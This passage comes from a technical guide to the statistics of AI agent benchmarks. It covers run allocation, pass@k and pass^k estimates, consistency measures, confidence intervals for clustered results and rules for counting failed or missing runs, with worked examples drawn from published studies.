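Running every task equally often wastes runs on tasks that the agent always passes or always fails. For the fixed-benchmark question, the variance of the score with nᵢ runs on task i is:

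(1/N²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ

For a given total number of runs, the standard error of the average success rate is smallest when nᵢ, the number of runs of task i, is proportional to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the agent's chance of success on that task. This rule is called *Neyman allocation*. If a benchmark has 20 tasks on which the agent's chance of success is 1% or 99%, and 10 on which it is 50%, eight runs of every task (240 in total) give a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. Three runs of each predictable task and 18 of each uncertain one also total 240, but give a standard error of 1.5 points. With the same number of runs for every task, reaching 1.5 points would take about 13 runs per task.

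Testers don't know an agent's chance of success on each task in advance, but they can start with a pilot of two or three runs per task and add more runs where the results vary. The pilot will miss some tasks with uncertain outcomes. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on a task, two runs will give the same result half the time, and three runs will all give the same result a quarter of the time.

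Stopping after identical pilot results also biases the score. An example is a task with a 90% chance of success that gets two pilot runs, then six more only if the pilot results differ.

| Pilot result | Chance | Average final score for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes | 81% | 100% |
| One pass, one failure | 18% | 80% |
| Two failures | 1% | 0% |

The average over these cases is 95.4%, although the true rate is 90%. The pilot was most likely to produce two passes, and the rule then allowed no further runs in which the agent could fail.

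In *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid this bias in two ways. They give every task at least one new run after the pilot, even if all its pilot runs agreed. They also average the pilot scores and the new scores separately, then combine the two averages using a weight chosen before testing begins. Both averages are unbiased, so the combination is too. They allocate the extra runs using a statistical model that estimates, from the results on all tasks, how uncertain each task's score still is.

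The method was tested with results from six models on 18 groups of questions in mathematics, science and programming. Compared with dividing the runs equally, it reduced the variance by 12.8% on average with a total of 8 runs per task, and by 33.6% with 64. Knowing every chance of success in advance would have reduced it by about 60%.

The reduction at 8 runs is about what one extra run per task would provide. Testers must also wait for the whole pilot to finish before they can allocate the remaining runs. Shen and colleagues shortened the wait by starting likely runs early, but still found no clear time saving at 8 runs per task, though they did at 16 or more. Agent runs vary more in length than answers to questions do, so the break-even point for agents could be different.

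Testers who plan five runs per task have little reason to use this method. It suits large comparisons on a fixed set of tasks, such as one that needs 24 runs on each of 30 tasks to detect a 5-point difference. It does not reduce task-to-task variance, so testers who want to draw conclusions about other tasks should first spend money on adding tasks.

### Choosing the numbers

No single number of runs is right for every benchmark. Testers can work out their own as follows.

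1. **Write down the claim.** Decide whether it concerns these tasks, other tasks like them, or a model in any harness. A claim about harnesses requires testing several of them. For a comparison, also decide the smallest difference that would change a decision.

2. **Run a pilot.** Run every task two or three times, estimate σ_w² and σ_b², and note what share of runs reaches each phase.

3. **For a comparison on fixed tasks, calculate the runs.** With N tasks and a pilot for both agents, each needs n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_w² of agent A + σ_w² of agent B)/(N × δ²) runs per task, with δ as a fraction. Without a pilot, use the largest possible variance, 0.25, for both. Detecting 10 points on 30 tasks then takes at most 14 runs per task.

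4. **For a score that should apply to other tasks, calculate the tasks.** Choose R from the formula for R*, then set N to (σ_b² + σ_w²/R) divided by the square of the standard error wanted. With the variances used above, three runs per task and a target of 5 points, this gives 80 tasks. Even unlimited runs would reduce the number only to 72. The tasks should come from as many repositories as possible. For a comparison between agents, replace σ_b² with σ_diff² and σ_w² with 2σ_w².

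5. **Adjust for late phases.** Divide the number of observations needed by the share of runs that reach the phase. If the result is unaffordable, or if whole tasks never get that far, start the phase from a prepared container.

6. **Fix the numbers before the main test.** Adding runs until one agent pulls ahead makes a false alarm more likely. If the budget is too small for the difference chosen in step 1, calculate the smallest difference it can detect and publish that figure with the results. A team with 30 tasks and money for five runs of each would then know before it starts that it probably can't confirm a 5-point improvement.

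## Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

Two measures distinguish an agent that always solves the same tasks from one that solves most tasks only some of the time. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. Testers average each over the tasks in a benchmark. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

The first measure, success in at least one of several attempts, comes from code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, which then wrote short Python functions, and credits it to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. It suits that task because a model can write a hundred versions of a short function with little compute, and unit tests can pick out one that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced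 pass^k, which measures success on every attempt, for customer-service agents because they have to handle the same request correctly for every customer who makes it.

### Estimating both from the same runs

Suppose an agent passes c of m runs at a task. The estimates come from every possible group of k runs among the m:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. With three passes in five runs and k = 2, there are ten pairs of runs. One pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 90%. Three pairs consist of two passes, so pass^2 is 30%.

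The estimates from groups of runs are correct on average. Using the observed success rate of 0.6 instead gives 1 − 0.4² = 84% for pass@2 and 0.6² = 36% for pass^2. Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut is biased for pass@k, and the same is true for pass^k. If the agent's true chance of success is 60%, the true pass^2 is 36%, but squaring the observed rate from five runs gives 40.8% on average, because an observed rate above 60% raises the square more than a rate equally far below 60% lowers it.

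These formulas need at least k runs per task, and more are better. With five runs, the estimate of pass^5 for a task can only be 0 or 1. With ten runs, it averages over 252 groups of five.

m must also be the number of separate runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the mistake of counting unit tests instead. If one run passes four of its ten tests, setting m = 10 and c = 4 gives a pass@5 of 97.6%, although the agent made only one attempt and failed. Counting GitAgent's four phases as four attempts would be the same mistake.

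### Equal averages, different reliability

Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on both measures.

| | Chance on task 1 | Chance on task 2 | Average | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |

Squaring the average gives 25% for both agents, which is wrong for agent A. The average of the squares of several numbers is never smaller than the square of their average, and the same holds for higher powers. Raising a benchmark's mean success rate to the power k therefore makes an agent look less reliable than it is whenever its chances of success differ between tasks. Anthropic's example is an agent with a 75% success rate, which passes three runs in a row about 42% of the time. That is correct for one task, or for a benchmark where every task has a 75% chance of success, but not generally for a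 benchmark where 75% is only the average.

The error can be enormous. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both measures from their ten runs per task on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | One attempt | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

If DeepSWE-preview had its average 34.4% chance of success on every task, it would be expected to succeed at least once in five runs on 87.9% of tasks and all five times on 0.5%. The real figures are much closer together because many tasks were consistently easy or hard for it. In a typical set of five runs, it passed 15.5% of the tasks every time, failed 47.1% every time and had mixed results on the remaining 37.4%. Devstral-2 had mixed results on 27.1%.

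Changing the harness can raise the success rate more than making more attempts. The largest gain from five attempts was 24.9 percentage points, when Devstral-2 in the R2E-Gym harness at temperature 0 went from 35.4% to 60.3%. In the nano-agent harness, the same model at the same temperature reached 63.8% with one attempt.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, uses pass^3 divided by the average success rate as a single measure of robustness. This ratio is the chance that, after one successful run at a randomly chosen task, two more runs at the same task will both succeed. The equivalent ratio for five runs is 0.45 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.77 for Devstral-2.

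A published average is not enough to calculate either measure. GitAgent passed the apply phase in 38 of 60 photo-restoration runs, with five runs for each of 12 queries. It could have passed between zero and seven of the queries every time, and between eight and 12 at least once. The number of passes for each query would have been enough to calculate both measures.

### Recognising the run that worked

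A high pass@k helps a user only if something can pick out the successful run. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters, using a version of Codex further trained on correct functions. It solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when they selected the answer using the unit tests, but only 44.5% when they selected the answer to which the model had given the highest average probability.

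The best settings for an agent can also depend on k. For one smaller Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, which are more likely to include a correct one when they vary. A developer who tunes an agent for pass@100 may make it worse for someone who runs it once.

pass^k is the better measure when nobody checks an agent's work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable when it works alone. pass^k can also separate agents with similar pass@k scores. According to *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), scores on another tool-use benchmark, APIFlow-Bench, spanned 44 percentage points when all five runs had to succeed, but only 7 when one success was enough.

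pass@k has a further use for people who maintain benchmarks. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in all of 100 runs, the task or its grader is more likely to be broken than the model is to be incapable.

Both measures magnify errors in the phase checks. If a check wrongly passes one failed run in ten, independently each time, an agent that never succeeds would have a pass@5 of 41%. If it instead wrongly fails one successful run in ten, an agent that always succeeds would have a pass^5 of 59%. The average success rate would be off by only 10 percentage points in either case, while the errors in pass@k and pass^k grow with k.

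### Repeating setup and repeating use

Repeated attempts help most in the setup phase, because a user or a program can test a finished environment before relying on it. If Sniffles fails on a small standard file, the agent can discard the container and start again. A wrong answer in the apply phase is harder to spot. If five runs report five different numbers of structural variants, at least four are wrong, but a user can't tell from the counts alone which one, if any, is right.

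Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of installing a program and, once it is installed, an 80% chance of using it correctly. A single run then succeeds 48% of the time. If the agent can try setup up to five times and a reliable check finds a working copy, the success rate rises to about 79%. Five complete runs contain at least one right answer 96% of the time, but a user who can't tell which runs are right and picks one at random still gets a right answer 48% of the time.

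An agent that stores its work needs to install a program only once but has to use it correctly for every later request, so pass@k is a sensible measure of setup and pass^k of apply. Calculating pass^k for the apply phase alone requires containers where setup is already complete. Otherwise, if only two of five runs on a task get through setup, there are too few apply attempts to estimate pass^3.

In *PIPer*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) tested how well models set up the 329 Python repositories in EnvBench. Each model made five attempts per repository, each time writing an installation script without seeing the result of any command. PIPer itself is a small model that they trained for this task, partly on the same repositories.

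| Model | Repositories set up in an average run | Set up at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 25 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 29 |
| PIPer | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.2 | 29 |

PIPer did better than Qwen3-32B in an average run, but over five runs Qwen3-32B set up more repositories at least once. The better model for setup therefore depends on how many attempts the user can make.

### Retries inside one run

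An agent that sees an error, changes its script and tries again is still in its first run. The formulas for pass@k and pass^k treat attempts as separate, each starting fresh with no memory of the others, but a retry within a run continues from the earlier attempt. The retry can be more likely to succeed because the agent has read the error message, or less likely because the agent is still working from the same mistaken idea.

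*SWE-rebench* (2025) compared two ways of setting up 18 tasks from SWE-bench. A model that wrote installation instructions without running them set up 6 tasks with one candidate set of instructions per task, 8 with three and 9 with ten. An agent that could run commands and respond to the results set up 8 in a single run, as many as the model did with three candidates, though 18 tasks are too few for a precise comparison.

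A run includes every retry before the final submission, so one run can involve much more work than another. A fair comparison therefore also needs the time or cost per run.

### Comparisons with different numbers of attempts

pass@k can only rise as k increases, so comparing one agent's pass@5 with another's pass@1 favours the first. Kovrigin and colleagues note that PIPer's 27 repositories in five attempts beat GPT-5's 25 in one, at less than a fourteenth of the cost. They measure cost by the price per token, however, and five attempts use about five times as many tokens. If the scripts are of similar length, the real saving is closer to threefold. Comparing agents at equal cost is reasonable, but it answers a different question from comparing them at equal k, where GPT-5 leads by 43 to 27.

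The February 2026 paper on HerAgent has mismatches in the other direction. Li and colleagues say they used the same k as earlier work, but their results tables show different numbers of attempts on three of the four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | HerAgent | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| EnvBench, 96 repositories | 42 in 1 attempt | 9 in 5 attempts (GPT-5) |
| Repo2Run-Bench, 122 repositories | 110 in 3 attempts | 109 in 5 attempts (Repo2Run) |
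| ExecutionAgent-Bench, 50 projects | 41 in 3 attempts | 33 in 3 attempts (ExecutionAgent) |
| Installamatic-Bench, 40 repositories | 34 in 3 attempts | 21 in 10 attempts (Installamatic) |

Even the third row is uncertain, because the text of the paper gives five attempts for that benchmark.

HerAgent had fewer attempts, so matching k would probably widen its lead. But on EnvBench, GPT-5 alone wrote each script without feedback, while HerAgent, which also used GPT-5, could take up to 200 steps to run and repair its script within one attempt. The result of 42 against 9 is therefore good evidence that feedback helps, but little evidence of how HerAgent compares with another agent that has feedback. On the other three benchmarks, HerAgent's results also depend on its own, more lenient definition of success.

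### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues propose a measure of whether an agent gets the same result each time, pass or fail. They calculate (2p̂ − 1)² for each task, where p̂ is the observed success rate, then average over tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five results match, 0.36 if four match, and 0.04 if only three match. An earlier preprint misstated the calculation, so testers should use the formula from the 2026 conference version.

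An agent that fails every task has a perfect outcome consistency of 1, so the measure means little without the success rate. It is also too high on average when there are few runs. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but it scores 0.2 on average when run five times, because chance often produces a lopsided split between successes and failures. Testers can avoid this by calculating 1 − 2 × (pass@2 − pass^2) from the estimates given earlier. This equals outcome consistency when runs are unlimited, and its average is correct even with few runs.

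The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 GAIA questions and 26 of the 50 τ-bench airline tasks. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Outcome consistency was low for every model, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

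Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a task in more ways. Some of the difference could also come from small models failing the same tasks every time, which counts as consistency.

They also combined consistency, robustness to changes in the task's wording and environment, and the accuracy of the agent's stated confidence into one reliability score. Over 24 months of releases, success rates rose steadily, while this score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. They used only one harness for each benchmark, so the results could differ with another. They set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it, and warn that this may make agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use.

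## Reporting averages, standard deviations and intervals

Testers often publish success rates in a form such as 69% ± 5. The figure after the ± can be a standard deviation over repeats of the benchmark, a standard deviation over tasks, a standard error, or half the width of a confidence interval. For the same results, one of these can be several times as large as another.

### Several meanings of "±"

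In this made-up example, an agent attempts each of six tasks once per round for five rounds. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Task's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
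| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Round score | 67% | 83% | 50% | 67% | 83% | 70% |

Let N be the number of tasks, R the number of rounds, aᵣ the score of round r, p̂ᵢ the success rate on task i, and m the average, 70%.

| What "±" stands for | Formula | Value in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over rounds | √[Σ(aᵣ − m)²/(R − 1)] | 13.9 |
| Standard deviation over tasks | √[Σ(p̂ᵢ − m)²/(N − 1)] | 41.5 |
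| Standard error for these tasks | 13.9/√R | 6.2 |
| Standard error for tasks of this kind | 41.5/√N | 16.9 |
| 95% interval for these tasks | 2.78 × 6.2 | 17.3 |
| 95% interval for tasks of this kind | 2.57 × 16.9 | 43.5 |

The same 30 runs could therefore appear as 70% ± 6 or 70% ± 44. The standard deviation over rounds shows how much the score changes when testers repeat the benchmark. The standard deviation over tasks shows how unevenly the agent performs across tasks, and it can be large even if every round gives identical results.

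A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. With plenty of data, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average. With only five rounds or six tasks, the standard deviation is itself uncertain, so the *t-distribution* gives larger multipliers of 2.78 and 2.57, respectively. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) uses the same method for an average over rounds.

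Some testers instead publish the standard deviation of the individual passes and failures. This gives no information beyond the average, because for a success rate p it is always about √(p(1 − p)). At a 70% success rate it is about 46 percentage points, whether the agent fails the same tasks every time or fails at random.

Lyu and colleagues said they would report the average and standard deviation of GitAgent's success rate, but their results table has only averages. They attribute some instability in the results partly to the model's randomness and partly to network problems, but they don't quantify it.

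Readers can't recover the standard deviation from the averages. The 38 successes in 60 photo-restoration runs could have come from rounds with 8, 8, 8, 7 and 7 successes out of 12, or from rounds with 12, 12, 12, 2 and 0. The standard deviation over rounds would be about 5 percentage points in the first case and 51 in the second.

### How well five rounds measure a standard deviation

Lyu and colleagues did not publish a standard deviation over their five rounds, and an estimate from so few rounds would have been imprecise. If round scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate. For an estimate of 5 points, the interval is about 3 to 14 points.

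Roig approximates the relative error of a standard deviation over R rounds as 1/√(2(R − 1)). This is about 35% for five rounds and 27% for eight, and reducing it to 10% takes 51 rounds. Claims that one agent is more consistent than another therefore need care, because with five rounds each, one agent's standard deviation has to be more than three times the other's before the difference is convincing.

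The variation within each task gives a steadier estimate of the standard deviation of a round score. In the example, the estimated run-to-run variance is 0.20 for task D, 0.30 for task E and zero for the other four tasks, an average of 0.083. The estimated standard deviation is then √(0.083/6), or 11.8 points, compared with the 13.9 calculated from the five round scores. With 30 tasks, this method uses far more information than an estimate from five round scores.

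The within-task calculation assumes that luck on one task is independent of luck on the others. If the model service is slow during round 3 and several tasks fail together, the calculation will miss part of the effect, but the standard deviation over rounds will include it. Publishing the round scores lets readers check for this.

### Pooled and equally weighted averages

GitAgent's 69.4% is a pooled average, in which every run has equal weight. Giving the four repositories equal weight produces a higher figure:

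(67.5 + 63.3 + 100 + 69.1)/4 = 75.0%

The two averages differ only because of Sniffles, which the agent used successfully every time. Sniffles accounts for 9% of the runs in the pooled average but has a quarter of the weight in the other average. Without Sniffles, both averages are about 66.5%.

The pooled average is right for users whose requests have the same mix as the benchmark. The equally weighted average measures how well the agent does on a typical repository, but it is more sensitive to luck because three Sniffles queries count as much as twelve photo queries. A user who mostly restores photographs should use the 63.3% instead. Testers should choose the weights before they see the results, so that they can't pick the more flattering average.

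### An interval for 118 successes in 170 runs

GitAgent ran each query five times, so its 170 runs aren't independent evidence about other queries. If they were, the standard error for its 118 successes would be √(0.694 × 0.306/170), or 3.5 points, and the 95% interval would be 69.4% ± 7 points.

The *design effect* corrects for this. It is the factor by which repetition increases the variance compared with the same number of independent runs:

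design effect = 1 + (R − 1) × ICC

Lyu and colleagues don't report enough information to calculate an ICC, so this illustration uses the median of 0.744 from Zhou and colleagues' study of programming problems. With five runs per query, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.744, or about 4. The 170 runs then provide as much information about new queries as 43 independent runs. The interval doubles in width to 69.4% ± 14 percentage points, or roughly 56% to 83%.

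For the same queries, the variance of each run falls to (1 − 0.744) × 0.694 × 0.306, and the interval is about ±3.5 points. The simple ±7 is therefore off by a factor of about two for either question. Zhou and colleagues found errors of nearly the same size in their data.

### Clustered standard errors and resampling by task

Testers who have the result of every run don't need to borrow an ICC. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which group related results and allow them to rise and fall together. When the groups are tasks, the formula is:

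SE = √[Σ(sum of the deviations from m for task i)²]/(NR)

In the example, tasks A, B and C each have five passes, each 0.3 above the average, so the deviations for each task sum to 1.5. The sums for D, E and F are 0.5, −1.5 and −3.5. The squares of the six sums add up to 21.5, so the standard error is (√21.5)/30, or 15.5 percentage points. Treating the 30 runs as independent would give only 8.4 points.

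Miller found such gaps on real benchmarks. On DROP, where several questions refer to the same passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering raised the standard error by only 10%.

Resampling by task, a form of *bootstrap*, gives a similar answer without a formula:

1. Draw N tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and keep all the runs of each task drawn.
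2. Calculate the average success rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

To compare two agents, testers should draw the same tasks for both in each resample and record the difference. The method also works for conditional phase rates if testers recalculate the number of runs that reached the phase and the number that passed it in each resample. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library with a function that resamples whole groups this way.

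Both methods underestimate the uncertainty when there are few tasks. The 15.5 points above is lower than the 16.9 in the earlier table because the clustered formula doesn't correct for estimating the average from the same six tasks.

### Four repositories are too few

The underestimate is worse when runs are grouped into only four repositories. The clustered formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points for the reconstructed GitAgent counts, no larger than if all 170 runs were treated as independent. This is because three repositories happen to have similar success rates and the fourth, Sniffles, has few runs. Treating each repository's rate as one observation gives a standard error of 8.4 points for the 75.0% average. With four observations the multiplier is 3.18, so the interval is ±27 points, or 48% to 102%.

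In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured how often intervals fail when tasks come from few repositories. Qiu took the published results of 129 entries to SWE-bench Verified, repeatedly drew 40 of the 500 tasks, and resampled each draw by repository to make a 95% interval. The table shows how often the interval contained the entry's score on all 500 tasks.

| Repositories | Tasks from each | Intervals that contained the full score |
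|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 91% |
| 4 | 10 | 82% |
| 2 | 20 | 53% |
| 1 | 40 | 0% |

With one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. Qiu estimates the ICC between repositories from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (V − 1) × ICC), where V is the number of tasks per repository. The widened intervals again contained the true value 94% or 95% of the time, even with a single repository.

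The median intraclass correlation (ICC) between repositories was 0.034. GitAgent's ICC is probably higher, because its queries also depend on installing the repository. For a set of maths problems generated from templates, the ICC was about 0.74. Scores on 100 of these problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates.

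All these intervals treat the four repositories as a random sample from some wider group, but Lyu and colleagues picked them by hand, and no formula can correct for that.

### Why 15 out of 15 is not certainty

GitAgent passed all 15 Sniffles runs, so the usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero. That would imply that the agent can never fail.

This is the extreme case of a problem that Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found on small benchmarks in general in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Under the *central limit theorem* (CLT), averages of many independent values approximately follow a normal distribution, which justifies the multiplier of 1.96. With few values the approximation is poor, and intervals can shrink to zero width or extend above 100%.

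Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The researchers don't say how many questions make the usual method safe, because that depends on the benchmark. They recommend better methods at every benchmark size.

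One is the *Wilson interval*:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula pulls the centre of the interval towards 50% and never produces a limit outside 0% to 100%. The *Clopper–Pearson interval* guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. A simple Bayesian interval is based on the assumption that every success rate is equally likely before the runs. After S successes in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval is its middle 95%.

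| Method | 15 of 15 runs | 3 of 3 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 100% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 80% to 100% | 44% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 78% to 100% | 29% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 79% to 99.8% | 40% to 99% |

The middle column suits the three queries GitAgent attempted. For other Sniffles requests, the right-hand column is more realistic because it counts each query once. Even those limits may be too optimistic, since the three queries are so similar.

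All three alternatives assume independent results, so testers shouldn't apply them directly to repeated runs. For grouped results, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, scattered around an overall one. Their program tries many combinations of overall rate and scatter, and gives more weight to those that fit the results. In their simulations of grouped data, only this model had the right coverage at every sample size, while clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small benchmarks. A rougher alternative is to divide the numbers of runs and successes by the design effect before applying the Wilson formula.

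### Separate intervals in PhysDesignBench

NIST reports one estimate for the fixed benchmark and another for the task population. *PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) does much the same for an agent benchmark of 26 tasks, in which agents design optical components and circuits. Each design gets a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means it matches a reference value and an invalid design gets 0.

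The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the Claude Code harness through all 26 tasks three times.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average score | 0.316 |
| Standard deviation over the three rounds | 0.011 |
| Standard deviation over tasks | 0.225 |
| ICC | 0.93 |
| 95% interval for these tasks | 0.305 to 0.326 |
| 95% interval with resampled tasks | 0.230 to 0.400 |

The second interval is eight times as wide as the first. Most of the uncertainty comes from which 26 tasks the researchers wrote, so a reader who saw only 0.316 ± 0.011 might conclude that the benchmark measures the agent's design ability more precisely than it does.

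The first interval is also slightly too narrow because Momeni and colleagues calculated it by resampling the three runs of each task, which underestimates the variation between runs by a factor of √(2/3). Recalculating from the published scores gives an interval about 0.027 wide instead of 0.021.

Although the average was stable, scores on single tasks could vary widely between runs. On a task involving a device that separates eight wavelengths of light, the agent scored 0.340, 0.117 and 0. On three other tasks it scored 0 every time. Most of the other agents attempted each task only once. Their results can support an interval for the average score on tasks of this kind, such as 0.474 ± 0.090 for GPT-6 Astra, but an interval for these exact tasks would require repeated runs.

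### Timeouts, crashes and missing runs

Momeni and colleagues counted invalid designs as zeros in the average. On the 16 open-ended design tasks, the weakest agent, GLM 5.3 Flash in Claude Code, produced only two valid designs and averaged 0.061. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, produced a valid design for all 16 tasks and averaged 0.51. Averaging only the valid designs would have raised GLM 5.3 Flash's score to about 0.49, close to GPT-6 Astra's.

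Dropping failed runs has the same effect on a success rate. GitAgent had 52 unsuccessful runs in the recount. If testers blamed ten of them on the network and removed them, the success rate would rise from 118/170, or 69.4%, to 118/160, or 73.8%. Lyu and colleagues don't explain how they counted the runs that network problems affected.

Testers should settle these rules before the main test. The following rules separate failures of the agent from failures of the test machinery.

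| What happened | How to count it |
|---|---|
| The agent ran out of time, steps or output tokens | Failure |
| The model refused the task | Failure |
| The agent exceeded a published memory limit | Failure |
| The test machine crashed or the model service went down | Rerun the whole task from a fresh start |
| The run still has no result after the permitted reruns | Missing |
| The task or its test is broken | Remove the task for every agent |

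Terminal-Bench shows why the first two rows matter. The errors remaining in version 4.0 are largely refusals and runs that exceeded the output token limit. These are part of the model's behavior, and its users would encounter them too.

Some cases are harder to classify. If a container dies because other runs used up the machine's memory, that is an infrastructure failure, even if the agent stayed within its own limit. A single failed download is different because a capable agent can retry it. Losing access to GitHub for an hour is an infrastructure failure if the agent has to search it.

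Whoever decides whether to repeat a run should not know if it passed. Otherwise, testers may search the logs of failed runs for an excuse to repeat them, while leaving lucky passes alone. In the extreme case, rerunning every failure once would turn the published success rate into pass@2.

When runs are missing, testers can report the lowest and highest possible pass rates. If 60 of 100 runs passed, 30 failed and 10 are missing, the pass rate is between 60% and 70%. When the model service returned no response to five requests for one programming problem, Zhou and colleagues removed that problem for all 16 models to keep the comparison fair. The removal changed each model's pass rate by at most 0.72 points. But they counted answers that exceeded the time or memory limit as failures.

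Reports should also give the number of completed rounds next to each result, because the multiplier for a 95% interval depends on it. The multiplier is 2.36 with eight rounds and 4.30 with three. Roig planned eight rounds for each of 35 model configurations, but because of infrastructure problems, six configurations completed fewer, and two of those completed only three.

### A model results table

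A results table should let readers recalculate every rate and see what each interval covers. The example below is for an invented agent that attempted 40 tasks five times each, for a total of 200 runs. Each task uses a different repository.

| | Search | Setup | Apply | Store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached the phase | 200 | 180 | 150 | 120 |
| Runs that passed it | 180 | 150 | 120 | 114 |
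| **Cumulative rate** | 90% | 75% | 60% | 57% |
| 95% interval, these tasks | 88–92% | 72–78% | 56–64% | 53–61% |
| 95% interval, tasks of this kind | 79–96% | 62–85% | 47–72% | 44–69% |
| **Conditional rate** | 90% | 83% | 80% | 95% |
| 95% interval, tasks of this kind | 79–96% | 70–91% | 65–90% | 81–99% |

The intervals assume an ICC of 0.7 in every phase, which gives a design effect of 3.8. For tasks of this kind, the intervals are calculated by dividing the counts by 3.8 and then applying the Wilson formula. With real results, testers would replace this shortcut with resampling by task or the Bayesian model for grouped results.

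If a table compares several agents, testers should also publish the paired difference between agents, with its own interval, because two agents with overlapping intervals aren't necessarily equally good. Adding agents also raises the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference, since nine models make 36 pairs to compare. Chandrahas corrected for all 36 comparisons in a published table of scores on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models could still be due to chance. A benchmark with 40 tasks will separate far fewer neighbouring models.

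The settings belong directly below the results, since a change in any of them could change the rates.

| Setting | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Agent | Exact model version, harness version and temperature |
| Tasks | 40 requests for 40 repositories, none named in the request |
| Rounds | Five, each on a different date |
| End-to-end successes by round | 21, 25, 23, 22 and 23 of 40 (standard deviation 3.7 points) |
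| Starting state | Fresh container and empty store for every run |
| Limits | Two hours, 16 GB of memory and four processor cores per run |
| Phase checks | Published test scripts, with a list of accepted repositories |
| Weighting | Equal weight for every task |
| Timeouts | 11 runs, counted as failures |
| Infrastructure failures | Six runs, all repeated from a fresh start |
| Missing runs | None |
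| Data | One row per run, with the result of each phase |
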